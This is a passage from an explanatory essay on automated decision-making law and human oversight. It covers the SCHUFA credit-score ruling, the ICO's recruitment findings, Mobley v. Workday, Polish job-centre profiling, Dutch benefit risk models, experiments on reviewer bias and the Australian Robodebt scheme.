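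Sargeant and colleagues argue that UK equality law favours showing the officer every prediction, with a yellow flag on the uncertain ones, though they are unsure whether this leads to better decisions. An approve-only system needs a different remedy, because officers can infer that the software did not approve the applications they receive. The department could hold back a random sample of the applications its software would approve and mix them, unlabelled, into the officers' queue. Officers could then no longer assume that every file had failed an automatic check, and the department could compare how they treat applicants the software would have approved with how they treat the rest.

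## Where in the process the decision is made

The three views first disagree about when a person decides a case. If setting rules counts as deciding, the bank decided the woman's car loan application two years before she made it, when its risk committee chose 70 as the cut-off. If a person has to consider each case, the committee only designed a process, and nobody had decided her case when the letter went out. Supporters of testing and challenge care less about when the decision was made, but they still have to know which step to test and which result she can contest.

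Most of the legal duties apply to a "decision", so an organisation may escape them by attributing the decision to a step where an employee was present, or to another company.

### Five complications in processes with several stages

Reuben Binns and Michael Veale examined this problem under Article 22 of the GDPR in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, published in 2021. They found five complications:

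- People may review some cases while software settles the rest. Under the rules of ETIAS, the EU's scheme for visitors who don't need a visa, software approves travellers whose data match no watchlist or risk profile, and officials handle the others. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, concludes that Article 22 covers such automatic approvals as well as refusals.
- It can be unclear which step is the decision. From 2015 to 2020, UK Home Office software sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officers looked harder at those with high scores. The Home Office replied to critics that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them".
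- An effect can be possible for everyone but real for only a few. A bank's fraud program might check every customer's payments and freeze one account in 10,000. The law could treat the program as significant for all the customers it checks, or only for those whose accounts it freezes.
- An early automated step can rule out results that a person might have chosen later. If software shortlists 20 of 400 job applicants, the manager can study all 20 with care and still has no chance to hire the other 380.
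- Attention to the last step can hide the importance of earlier ones. SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting possible welfare fraud, produced risk reports on people whom officials might then investigate. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court found that submitting a report affected the person significantly, although it had no legal effect. The court left open whether Article 22 applied.

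Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could determine clearly, fairly and consistently where the decision is made in many realistic systems. Two years later, the EU's highest court answered that question for credit scores.

### When a score is already a decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether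 calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, divides Article 22 into three conditions: a decision, solely automated processing, and a legal or similarly significant effect. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. SCHUFA's computers produced that result by profiling, which met the second condition. For the third, the court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. The court held that producing a score is itself a decision when the score plays such a "determining role".

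The court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. She could demand one from the bank, but the bank generally doesn't know how the score was produced, so she could be left without an explanation from either company.

One objection to a broad reading of "decision" is that it makes the word "solely" redundant. Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, favoured a broad reading shortly before the ruling but acknowledged this problem. If every influential output were a decision, an organisation could never take a process outside Article 22 by adding a person at the end. The ruling mostly avoids this problem by treating a score as a decision only when the lender draws strongly on it. If an underwriter weighs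 the score against payslips and rent, the loan decision can still be a human one.

But this limit makes SCHUFA's legal position depend on how another company behaves. The same score can be a decision if the lender refuses everyone below a cut-off, but only information if the lender reads files. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explained, the CJEU did not have to investigate the lender's behaviour because it took the Wiesbaden court's description as given. Palmiotto expects the "determining role" test to be harder to apply where the facts are less clear.

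### What a person after the score can change

Before the ruling, regulators mostly looked at what the person later in the process could do. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) describes a 2021 case in which the Portuguese regulator considered exam software that gave each student a fraud score. The university argued that professors made the final decision. The regulator replied that without guidance on what the scores meant, professors might routinely confirm them. In the same year, the Spanish regulator accepted that Article 22 did not apply to the bank Caixabank because employees used their own judgement on customers' profiles. It still fined the bank €6 million for poor information about the profiling and invalid consent.

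Mike reads the SCHUFA ruling as consistent with this approach and takes the test to be whether the reviewer has the capacity and opportunity to reach a different conclusion. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) reads the ruling more strictly, so that a score can be the decision even if the person who follows it has real power to depart from it, provided the final result rests decisively on the score.

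The stricter reading fits the judgment better, because the CJEU relied on what banks did with low scores rather than on what their employees were permitted to do. If the underwriters in the example refuse nearly every referred applicant with a score above 65, those refusals may still count as automated decisions, even though the underwriters have the authority to approve these applicants.

However, a high refusal rate does not show whether underwriters are reviewing applications themselves. If they refuse 96 of every 100 applicants whom the model rates as poor risks, they may be neglecting their review and copying the model, or they may be reading the documents and agreeing with it, as they often should if the model is accurate. The CJEU's phrase "almost all cases" covers both possibilities.

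### Who has to prove that the score mattered

German courts disagreed for almost three years about what evidence an applicant needs. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a judgment of the regional court in Bayreuth (LG Bayreuth), the claimant had applied to several banks for consumer loans of about €2,500 to €3,000, and all of them refused. SCHUFA argued that she had to prove, for each refusal, that its score had been decisive. It also pointed out that its contracts prohibit customers from processing the score automatically.

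The court presumed that a business that pays for SCHUFA's scores relies on them, unless SCHUFA shows otherwise. SCHUFA offered no evidence of how its customers decided, so the clause in its contracts did not rebut the presumption. The judges thought it would be highly unusual, in automated mass business, for a lender to check a case individually after a bad SCHUFA report. The claimant still had to show that a lender had refused her on a particular occasion. The court remarked that SCHUFA may calculate scores however it likes until a score contributes to a decision like that.

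The court awarded her €3,000 and ordered SCHUFA to explain her score by stating, for each item of data, what the score would have been without it. If a score of 87% would have been 93% without one late phone bill, for example, she would know how much the bill had lowered her score and whether it was worth disputing.

A Leipzig court went further and accepted an abstract risk that the score would be decisive, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. Appeal courts demanded much more. In OLG Nürnberg (2025), the higher regional court in Nuremberg held that a mere possibility of influence is not enough, and that a score is not a decision if the recipient treats it as only one criterion. PayTechLaw reports that the appeal courts also cited banking and consumer rules that require lenders to consider income and assets. Because those rules only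 set out what lenders should do, they are weak evidence of how lenders' software works when it refuses credit.

On 21 October 2026 Germany's top civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, took a position closer to the applicants'. It sent four cases back to Dresden and named six appeal courts that had required too much proof (Rijo, 2026, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*). An applicant can now rely on the short time between the transmission of the score and the refusal (Pfitzer, 2026, *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*). One claimant had received a table in which his estimated probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% for enquiries by the same bank, with no explanation of the difference.

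The ruling is a sensible response to unequal access to evidence, because the applicant knows when the refusal arrived but can't see the lender's rules engine. Still, it mostly helps people who have already been refused. In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only once it hurts"), Hubrig (2026) warns that the rulings set a dangerous course, even though SCHUFA is replacing the scoring model they concern. The German courts focus mainly on real effects in answering Binns and Veale's question about possible and real ones.

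In Austria, a consumer applied online to the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft, which confirmed the contract and then rejected it within about a minute. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025), the country's data protection authority, handled a complaint against both the supplier and KSV1870, the credit agency whose score the supplier had used. The timing helped the authority reconstruct the whole decision process. *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, by datenschutz notizen, reports that the authority found no human involvement in the rejection and held that both companies had made automated decisions.

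The two decisions had different legal results. The supplier could rely on the exception for automated decisions necessary to enter into a contract, although it had failed to inform the consumer properly. KSV1870 had no contract with her, no statute that authorised its decision and no consent, so the authority prohibited it from calculating scores about her for such automated decisions unless she agreed. A refusal can therefore contain one lawful automated decision and one unlawful one, and an organisation that records only the final step would miss the unlawful one.

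Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has since restated the test in similar terms in VwGH (2026). Under this test, profiling is itself a decision if it largely guides what a third party does and so significantly affects the person profiled.

### Payment cards and a score of 74

The SCHUFA ruling deals with two companies, but in the example, one bank runs both the model and the rule. The ICO's draft guidance addresses this situation more directly, but two of its statements seem to conflict. One is that software rejecting a payment card only applies the business's own decision. The other is that designing a system does not count as involvement in its decisions.

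The bank could cite the first statement to defend its rule "decline if the model's score is 70 or more". People chose the rule, and the software makes a comparison as mechanical as checking the brand of a card. An applicant could cite the second statement and reply that choosing 70 was part of designing the system.

The payment-card example is about whether the software makes a decision about a person at all, which depends on whether anything in the process evaluates personal information. The statement about designers matters only if the software does make such a decision. In that case, it means the organisation cannot count the designers as reviewers.

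So the first thing to establish is what the rule reads. Four rules show how the test works:

| Rule | What the software has to find out | Does it evaluate the person? |
|---|---|---|
| Reject cards of a brand the shop doesn't take | The brand of the card | No |
| Decline loan applicants under 18 | A date of birth | No |
| Decline anyone with fewer than 40 points in a table that staff wrote | Points for things like home ownership and missed payments, as a measure of reliability | Yes, by steps that people chose |
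| Decline if the model's score is 70 or more | An estimate of the risk of default | Yes, by steps that nobody wrote |

The statement about designers applies to the bank's rule. The number 74 is a judgement about how likely the applicant is to repay, which a model produced from her data, rather than a fact about her like the brand of her card. The risk committee did make a human decision when it set how much risk the bank would accept, but that decision was about the bank's policy rather than the applicant.

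The bank might still argue that its model only evaluates people, and that its rules engine makes the decision without evaluating anyone. This is the argument from the SCHUFA case applied within one company, and it would leave the applicant with the same gap in protection. UK courts don't have to follow the CJEU's ruling, which came after Brexit, but the ICO reaches a similar result in another example. A lettings platform analyses a person's rental history, landlord ratings and payments, then automatically allows or blocks a lease. The ICO treats this as the system's decision, although any such platform must have a preset point at which it refuses a lease.

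The regulator took a similar approach to real recruitment tools, in which algorithms gave candidates "fit" scores using weights that recruiters had set for qualities such as adaptability. Employers said that managers reviewed the scores and selected candidates by hand. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that, in practice, employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. Setting the weights did not count as involvement, even though it gave recruiters more say over each score than the bank's committee had over its model.

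According to the ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies*, an employer that wants to treat its hiring tool as mere decision support must have a human decide whether each candidate goes forward at every stage, including early steps that rule people out. The manager who studies only 20 of 400 applications would not meet this requirement.

The points table is the hardest of the four rules. Anyone can work out the result by hand, so it meets the standard that supporters of rule-based decisions set for themselves. The ICO's wording still seems to cover it, because the points add up to a judgement about the person. Even a single fact can be used to make such a judgement. Mike recounts that in 2019 Finland's data protection ombudsman found that the lender Svea Ekonomi fell under Article 22 when it automatically excluded credit applicants by an age threshold. The ombudsman objected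 that age does not describe a person's solvency or willingness to pay.

This suggests a difference between the Finnish case and the bank's rule against lending to minors. The bank uses the date of birth to determine whether an applicant is legally an adult, and the date is enough to establish that. Svea Ekonomi used age as a proxy for something else. A written rule resembles the payment-card example only when the fact it checks is the one the decision should depend on.

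### The AI Act draws its line elsewhere

The EU AI Act defines an AI system partly by its capacity to infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The preamble excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons", so the Act covers a learned model but not the points table, even if both produce the same refusals. Finland's law on automated administration uses almost the same distinction to decide which systems may close a case, allowing human-written rules and excluding machine learning.

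Whether a system is data-driven or deterministic makes little difference to the person who receives a refusal. In a 2022 review of Binns and Veale's paper for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, Mireille Hildebrandt warned that AI legislation would leave gaps in protection wherever deterministic software supports decisions if it covered only data-driven systems.

The definition is harder to apply when a human-written rule uses a model's output. One reading treats the components separately, with the scoring model as an AI system and the rules engine as ordinary software. A bank could then document and test its model as the Act requires while treating the cut-off as a business matter. Another reading treats the components as a single system that refuses loans, and that system does not run solely on human-written rules because one of its inputs is an inference.

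The second reading fits the Act's duties better. A person can oversee a credit model effectively only if she can disregard its score before it affects the applicant. In the example bank, the rules engine acts on the score within a second, so any chance to intervene has to come within that second. Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role when an organisation makes certain significant decisions based on a high-risk system's output. A refusal is still based on that output when a rule turns the score into the refusal.

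The AI Act does not require a person to make the decision in place of the cut-off. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that an organisation can meet the Act's oversight requirements and still make an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. A bank that complies with one law has to check separately that it complies with the other.

### Does Workday only carry out employers' criteria?

Who makes the decision is also disputed in *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case in the federal court for northern California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's hiring software, and every application failed. He alleges that the software's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday argues that it supplies tools and that employers set the criteria and make the decisions.

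In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the central claims proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. She wrote that, according to the complaint, the software was "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth" but recommending some candidates and rejecting others, which is a traditional part of hiring. She contrasted this with an employer filtering applicants in a spreadsheet, where the spreadsheet's maker takes no part in the choice. According to the complaint, Mobley received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

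The contrast with the spreadsheet resembles the one between a payment card and a score, but the legal tests differ. In SCHUFA, the CJEU asked how strongly the lender relied on the score, while Lin looked mainly at the function that employers had allegedly handed over to Workday. Under her approach, a vendor whose customers tick "must have a driving licence" is in a much better position than one whose model ranks applicants by their resemblance to past hires, even if employers follow both tools' results equally often.

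In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, open to applicants aged 40 and over whom Workday's tools had allegedly screened out since September 2020. Workday had told the court that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. In July 2025 Lin extended the group to people screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. These rulings concerned what Mobley had alleged and whom his lawyers could notify. They did not establish whether the tools discriminated or how often a recruiter looked at an application before rejection. Those facts will matter because some employers may have used Workday's recommendations as a cut-off and others as one piece of information among several.

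### A letter without a decision behind it

SCHUFA's critics and Mobley want the law to recognize a decision earlier in the process than the companies admit. A court can also find that there was no decision at all. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer owed income tax and interest. A tax officer entered details into a program that generated a letter from a template, and didn't read it before it went out. The letter said the tax office would accept about A$839,000, including interest, by a set date. Pintarich paid. The tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed the interest.

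He argued that the letter recorded a decision to waive the rest. The Full Federal Court disagreed, two to one. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. The officer had never considered waiving the interest, so the letter expressed a conclusion that nobody had reached. Justice Kerr dissented, warning that automated systems were already challenging the expectation that each decision involves a human mind, and that the law had to adapt.

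The program contained no AI and did not evaluate Pintarich, so the case is not evidence about the quality of automated judgements. It matters because of how the majority defined a decision. Their definition required human consideration, which allowed the tax office to disown its own letter on the ground that no one there had thought about it. If a court applied the same reasoning to an automatic refusal, the person refused could have no decision to challenge in court.

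The CJEU avoids this result by defining a decision mainly by its effect on the person, which is the better starting point for a law meant to protect people from automation. Whether anyone considered the case then bears on whether the decision was lawful, and an organisation that failed to consider it cannot use that failure to deny that it made a decision.

### When the law says "may" and the software cancels

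Australian social security law deals with the problem in *Pintarich* by treating a computer's decision as the responsible official's. This gives the claimant a decision to appeal, but it doesn't mean that an official considered the case. An example is the Targeted Compliance Framework, which since 2018 has recorded whether jobseekers attend appointments and meet their other obligations, and has imposed consequences such as suspending or cancelling payments. It applies written rules and needs no AI model.

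From April 2022, the law required the authorities to exercise discretion before cancelling payments in certain cases, but the software continued to cancel them as before. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported that 964 jobseekers had lost their income support this way between April 2022 and July 2024. The employment department, which was responsible for the framework, had stopped these cancellations in July 2024. The department and Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, both accepted the Ombudsman's recommendations.

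Here the wording of the law determines where the decision belongs. A legislature that writes "must cancel" has already made the choice, and software can carry it out if the recorded facts are right. If the law says "may cancel", a choice made earlier by the people who programmed the system is not enough. Adding a model that scored each jobseeker's likely hardship, and a rule to spare everyone above 70, would have given the department a finer rule, but nobody would have been exercising the discretion.

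The 964 cancellations took place over about 27 months, or roughly 36 a month across the country. That is few enough that one official could have considered them all by opening fewer than two files each working day.

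## Whether reviewers change the outcomes they are shown

An official who had opened those 964 Australian files might still have cancelled every payment. Individual review protects people only if reviewers sometimes change the result they are shown, and do so mainly when it is wrong. Supporters of individual review think staff will do this if they have enough time, information and authority. Ben Green and others who prefer testing doubt it. Field studies show what staff do under real workloads, but usually not which cases they got wrong. Experiments can measure those mistakes, though in much simpler conditions than those in an office.

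### How a score decides who gets a reader

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026) found employers using recruitment tools to make solely automated decisions. It is based on evidence from more than 30 employers that spoke to the ICO between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO did not audit these employers, and they took part voluntarily, so firms with the weakest procedures may well have stayed away.

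Employers mostly used the tools before applicants had any direct contact with a person, and often for jobs that attract many applicants. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company that gets around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. One manager spending five minutes on each application would take 833 hours, or about five months, to read them all.

In one of the ICO's case studies, a recruiting manager can see each candidate's answers and an overall score of red, amber or green. She has been trained to review all the scores, but in practice she starts with the green candidates, may look at some amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though she makes them.

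This tool can exclude red candidates without a rule that rejects them. The manager has places to fill, and an hour with the green candidates will probably fill some of them, while an hour with the red ones might turn up one person the tool underrated. The score therefore determines how she spends her time, and she is least likely to review the people who most need someone to question their score. An employer that looked for evidence of human review only among its successful hires would overestimate how common it is.

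The ICO examined procedures, not outcomes, so its study doesn't establish how many red candidates a careful reader would have put through. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

### Polish counsellors who almost never changed the profile

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help. Those in the third, roughly 30% of the total, could get almost none. The software used a fixed formula and no AI. A counsellor interviewed the person and ticked answers from a list, and the program added up points and recommended a profile based on the total. The counsellor could accept the recommendation or change it.

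*Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) reports ministry figures showing that counsellors changed the profile the computer recommended in 0.58% of cases. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) puts the share below 4%. Counsellors knew they could change the recommendation, since 49.3% of them had done so at least once.

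Accepting the computer's profile was much easier than changing it. A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, and the software displayed a reminder that it recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but also feared repercussions if someone later questioned a change. According to the EDPS, managers in some offices discouraged or prohibited changes.

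In 2014 there was an average of 234 unemployed people per counsellor. The average interview that December took 5.2 minutes, and in 2015 most took four minutes or less. The interviews were far longer than the 1.2 seconds Cigna's doctors spent on a claim, but counsellors had to ask 16 questions and record the answers. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that some questions were never asked directly.

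The formula's accuracy is unlikely to explain why counsellors changed so few classifications. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that officials had tuned the formula to put 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others, without trying to estimate anyone's chances of finding work. Officials later changed the targets to 70% and 15%, and expected this to affect the classification of more than 10% of unemployed people. This one adjustment was therefore likely to move more people than all the counsellors' corrections, which supports the argument for testing the system itself.

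The counsellors used their own judgement, but mostly before the result appeared. The question about obstacles to finding work had 22 possible answers, none of which covered homelessness or a criminal record, so one counsellor recorded a homeless person's problem as "too much competition". Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. The log of changed profiles does not include decisions that counsellors made through the answers they ticked. Unemployed people could not see those answers and had no right of appeal.

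*How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, argues that research on oversight has concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected the setting. It groups the influences on Polish caseworkers into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. This fits the other evidence, because even a counsellor who thought entirely independently would have had only a few minutes, a warning on the screen, and perhaps a manager who did not want any changes.

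### Dutch officials and the applications a model picked

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the Dutch tax authorities' risk classification model scored childcare-benefit applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. The authorities used it from April 2013 to November 2019 to choose which new applications and changes staff would handle manually, according to a letter to parliament on the government's publications site, Officiële bekendmakingen. Dienst Toeslagen, the Dutch benefits agency, says that staff, not the model, always decided whether anyone was entitled to benefit.

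An analysis on the site of the Dutch senate, Eerste Kamer (2024), found no indication that reviewers treated the model's selections more harshly than other applications, as would be expected if a high-risk label prejudiced them. Staff marked the model's selections for "different treatment" more often than applications in the comparison groups, but this rarely led to further action. The results were otherwise very similar.

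This is some evidence that officials can disagree with a label. But the model may also have been poor at finding inaccurate applications, so its selections contained little for staff to correct. Comparing outcomes can't show which explanation is right. It also can't show what staff knew about the reasons for a selection, which affects how well they can check it. An official who learns that the model selected a file because of a sudden rise in childcare hours can ask for the nursery's invoices. If she learns only that the file is high-risk, she has to search all of it or treat the label itself as grounds for suspicion.

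Careful review also couldn't undo the delay caused by being selected. New applicants got no money until an official had finished the review, while families already receiving benefit stayed on their old amount. Amnesty International regards the use of the model as discriminatory. If a model selects one group more often than another, that group waits more often, even when officials treat every file alike.

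### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers correct a biased system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" ones used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly.

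In summer 2023, 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking each chose between two applicants 12 times. A third had no AI advice, a third had advice from a fair model, and a third from a generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they picked had done. The screen graded every characteristic with pluses and minuses, so participants could see what the advice was based on. The researchers also warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

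The warning made no visible difference. Participants followed the generic model as readily as the fair one, though they followed neither closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following the advice every time, and the groups with AI earned no more on average than the group without it.

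Even this weak influence changed who was chosen. Without AI, participants favoured women over men. With the fair model that preference disappeared, and the generic model led participants to discriminate against women and against Italians. Participants' own preferences had about as much effect with AI as without it.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion (a reluctance to take a machine's advice) rather than automation bias (a tendency to accept it uncritically). These professionals rejected much of the advice but still discriminated in the same direction as the generic model's advice, so biased advice can affect outcomes even when reviewers don't accept it uncritically. The Joint Research Centre's summary, by EU Policy Lab (2025), concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

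The task was artificial and in one respect unfair to the reviewers, because the researchers deliberately gave the models and the participants the same facts about each applicant. Participants could not phone an applicant or read a covering letter. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they added value by assessing someone's particular situation, which they could not do in the experiment. They also wanted guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. When their own idea of fairness conflicted with their employer's interests, they put the employer first.

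### Wrong advice, time pressure and the order of reading

Medical experiments have found more deference. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and experienced radiologists were susceptible too. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short case histories. They chose less accurately when a model gave them a wrong recommendation with a brief, easily understood explanation. A plausible explanation, though meant to help reviewers find mistakes, can also make a mistake more convincing.

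It isn't obvious why the clinicians relied on the advice too much and the recruiters and bankers too little. People may defer when a task seems to need expertise they lack, and trust themselves when judging others. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a review of the research, finds that people generally rely on AI both too much and too little, and have trouble telling accurate outputs from inaccurate ones.

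The EDPS cites work from 2017 by the engineer Mary Cummings on aviation and similar fields, where people tend not to look for contrary information once a computer has offered a solution. The tendency can be worse when they have to act quickly. This suggests that an underwriter should read the file and form her own view before she sees the model's recommendation, but that is an inference. The Joint Research Centre's experiment did not vary the order, and participants who had stated their preferences beforehand went on to act on them, including the discriminatory ones.

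In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that organisations install an automatic system because it does a job better than people, and then ask people to check that it is doing the job properly. She wrote that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task", because people cannot redo the system's calculations in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

### Reviewers who did catch the errors

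Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, with a model's risk score as advice. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

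The workers had probably noticed that the score did not match what they knew from other sources, such as the caller's account of what was happening to the child, which the model did not use. The recruiters and bankers in the European experiment had only the facts that the model had used, and the radiologists were looking at the same image as the AI.

Three examples from such different settings can't prove that extra information was the cause, but they suggest that reviewers are most likely to be useful when they have information the model lacks. If an underwriter and the model both see only income, rent and missed payments, the model probably assesses them better than she does. She has a real advantage if she also has a letter from the applicant explaining that a drop in income was due to maternity leave.

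In-Mind reports that people working with an AI rarely do better than the AI alone, and that they sometimes introduce errors into outputs that were accurate or fair. The law may still require a person to hear the applicant or exercise discretion, even if this doesn't make decisions more accurate. But an organisation that promises that human review will make its decisions more accurate needs evidence from its own cases.

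### Why a low override rate proves little

Many organisations cite their override rate, the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer changes the proposed result, as evidence about their reviewers. Suppose that at each of three lenders, underwriters review 1,000 proposed refusals and correctly reverse 20. Each lender reports an override rate of 2%.

| Lender | Wrong refusals in the queue | Reversed | Left standing | Wrong refusals outside the queue |
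|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate model, attentive underwriters | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| B: poor model, passive underwriters | 150 | 20 | 130 | 0 |
| C: a rule refuses the doubtful cases first | 20 | 20 | 0 | 300 |

Lender C's rules engine automatically refuses anyone with less than a year of credit history. Its underwriters are as attentive as lender A's, but they never see the applicants they could have helped most. Rules also filtered the Dutch queue, so staff did not receive applications in which nothing had changed, those with an objection pending, or those that someone had recently checked. The letter to parliament therefore warned against judging the model's effects by the highest scores alone, because officials had not reviewed all of those cases.

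The Polish override figures are also hard to interpret, because some counsellors steered the result through their answers and so never had to override it. A high override rate is no more reassuring. Participants in the European experiment went against the advice about 45% of the time when the grades were two points apart, but did no better as a result.

The overall override rate can also hide a difference between the people a tool favours and those it rejects. If a hiring manager changes the outcome for 30 of the 200 candidates the tool rated green and none of the 600 it rated red, the worst rating, her override rate is 3.75% overall but zero for the red candidates.

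To tell lender A from lender B, someone has to know which refusals were wrong, and ordinary lending records are often not enough to determine that. As Sargeant and colleagues point out, a credit model predicts an event that has not happened and may never happen. An applicant who is refused a loan has no chance to show that she would have repaid it. Planted test cases with known answers avoid this problem.

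### What a rules engine or batch job can give a reviewer

The rules engine largely determines how much time a reviewer has for each case, because it controls how many cases reach her. A lender can limit each underwriter's daily queue to what she can read and have the nightly job hold the rest instead of refusing them. Waiting also harms applicants, as Dutch families with new claims found, so the lender still needs enough underwriters to clear the queue.

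Software also controls the order of work. If it sorts applications from best score to worst, the people with the lowest scores come up last, when the manager is tired or has already filled the places. Shuffling the queue takes no extra work and removes that disadvantage. The software can also hide the proposed result until the reviewer has entered a provisional view, although this takes longer and some reviewers will stick to a bad first impression.

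The most useful change to the information reviewers see is to add things the model did not use, such as the applicant's letter, a note of a phone call or a recent payslip. This can't make up for facts that nobody collected. If the list of possible answers has no entry for homelessness, nobody who later opens the file will see that the applicant is homeless.

Authority is harder to build into software. A designer can make disagreeing as easy as agreeing, for example by asking for a short reason in both cases or in neither, and can remove warnings that appear only when a reviewer changes a result. The EDPS also stresses a reviewer's intentions, which depend on what her employer rewards. If managers measure her by the number of cases she closes, she has a reason to agree quickly. In Poland, the override button worked, but counsellors whose managers had told them not to press it could not benefit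 from it.

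## Whether an appeal makes up for missing review

The third disagreement is over whether a decision may take effect before anyone reviews it, if the person affected can object later. Supporters of individual review say it may not, while most supporters of testing and challenge say it may. The UK now relies on a right to object later for most automated decisions. In Poland, unemployed people could not appeal against the profile a job centre gave them. If they could have, it might have mattered less that counsellors almost never changed a profile.

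The case for letting people object afterwards is that review goes to those who want it. A lender that refuses 4,000 applicants a month needs 867 staff hours to spend 13 minutes on each. If only 5% object, as Cigna expected of its patients, the lender can spend two hours on each objection and use 400 hours. Objections also tend to include information the model did not have, and reviewers seem to be most useful when they have such information.

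The argument that an appeal makes up for missing review assumes that people find out about the decision, understand it well enough to see what is wrong, can afford to object, and get a hearing before the harm is done. Two benefit systems tested those assumptions on a very large scale. Neither used AI, so they provide evidence about the effects of letters, deadlines and debt notices, but not about how often a model is wrong.

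### Robodebt asked people to disprove an average

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that time. The tax office's records mostly show income for a whole year. In the scheme now known as Robodebt, which began in 2015, the Department of Human Services compared those records with its own records of people's fortnightly earnings. When the two differed, it often divided the annual figure evenly across 26 fortnights, a method called income averaging.

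Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other half. She correctly reports no earnings and receives A$500 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule that takes away 50 cents of benefit for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, she was entitled to all of it. But averaging her earnings over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce her benefit to A$50. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850, although she owes nothing. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, who seldom need unemployment benefit for half the year.

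Before the scheme, officers examined about 20,000 mismatches a year and could ask employers for pay records. By late 2016, the department was sending about 20,000 notices a week. Figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) add up to about 1.15 million reviews over the life of the scheme, only 220,439 of them from before 2017.

The department could handle so many because it had stopped investigating them itself. It told recipients to confirm or correct the income figures, and if they did not reply or had no payslips, it used the average. Some of the alleged overpayments went back to 2010–11. People had to prove in practice that they did not owe a debt, although the law required the department to establish that they did. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the department's use of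 averaging was inaccurate and did not comply with the Social Security Act.

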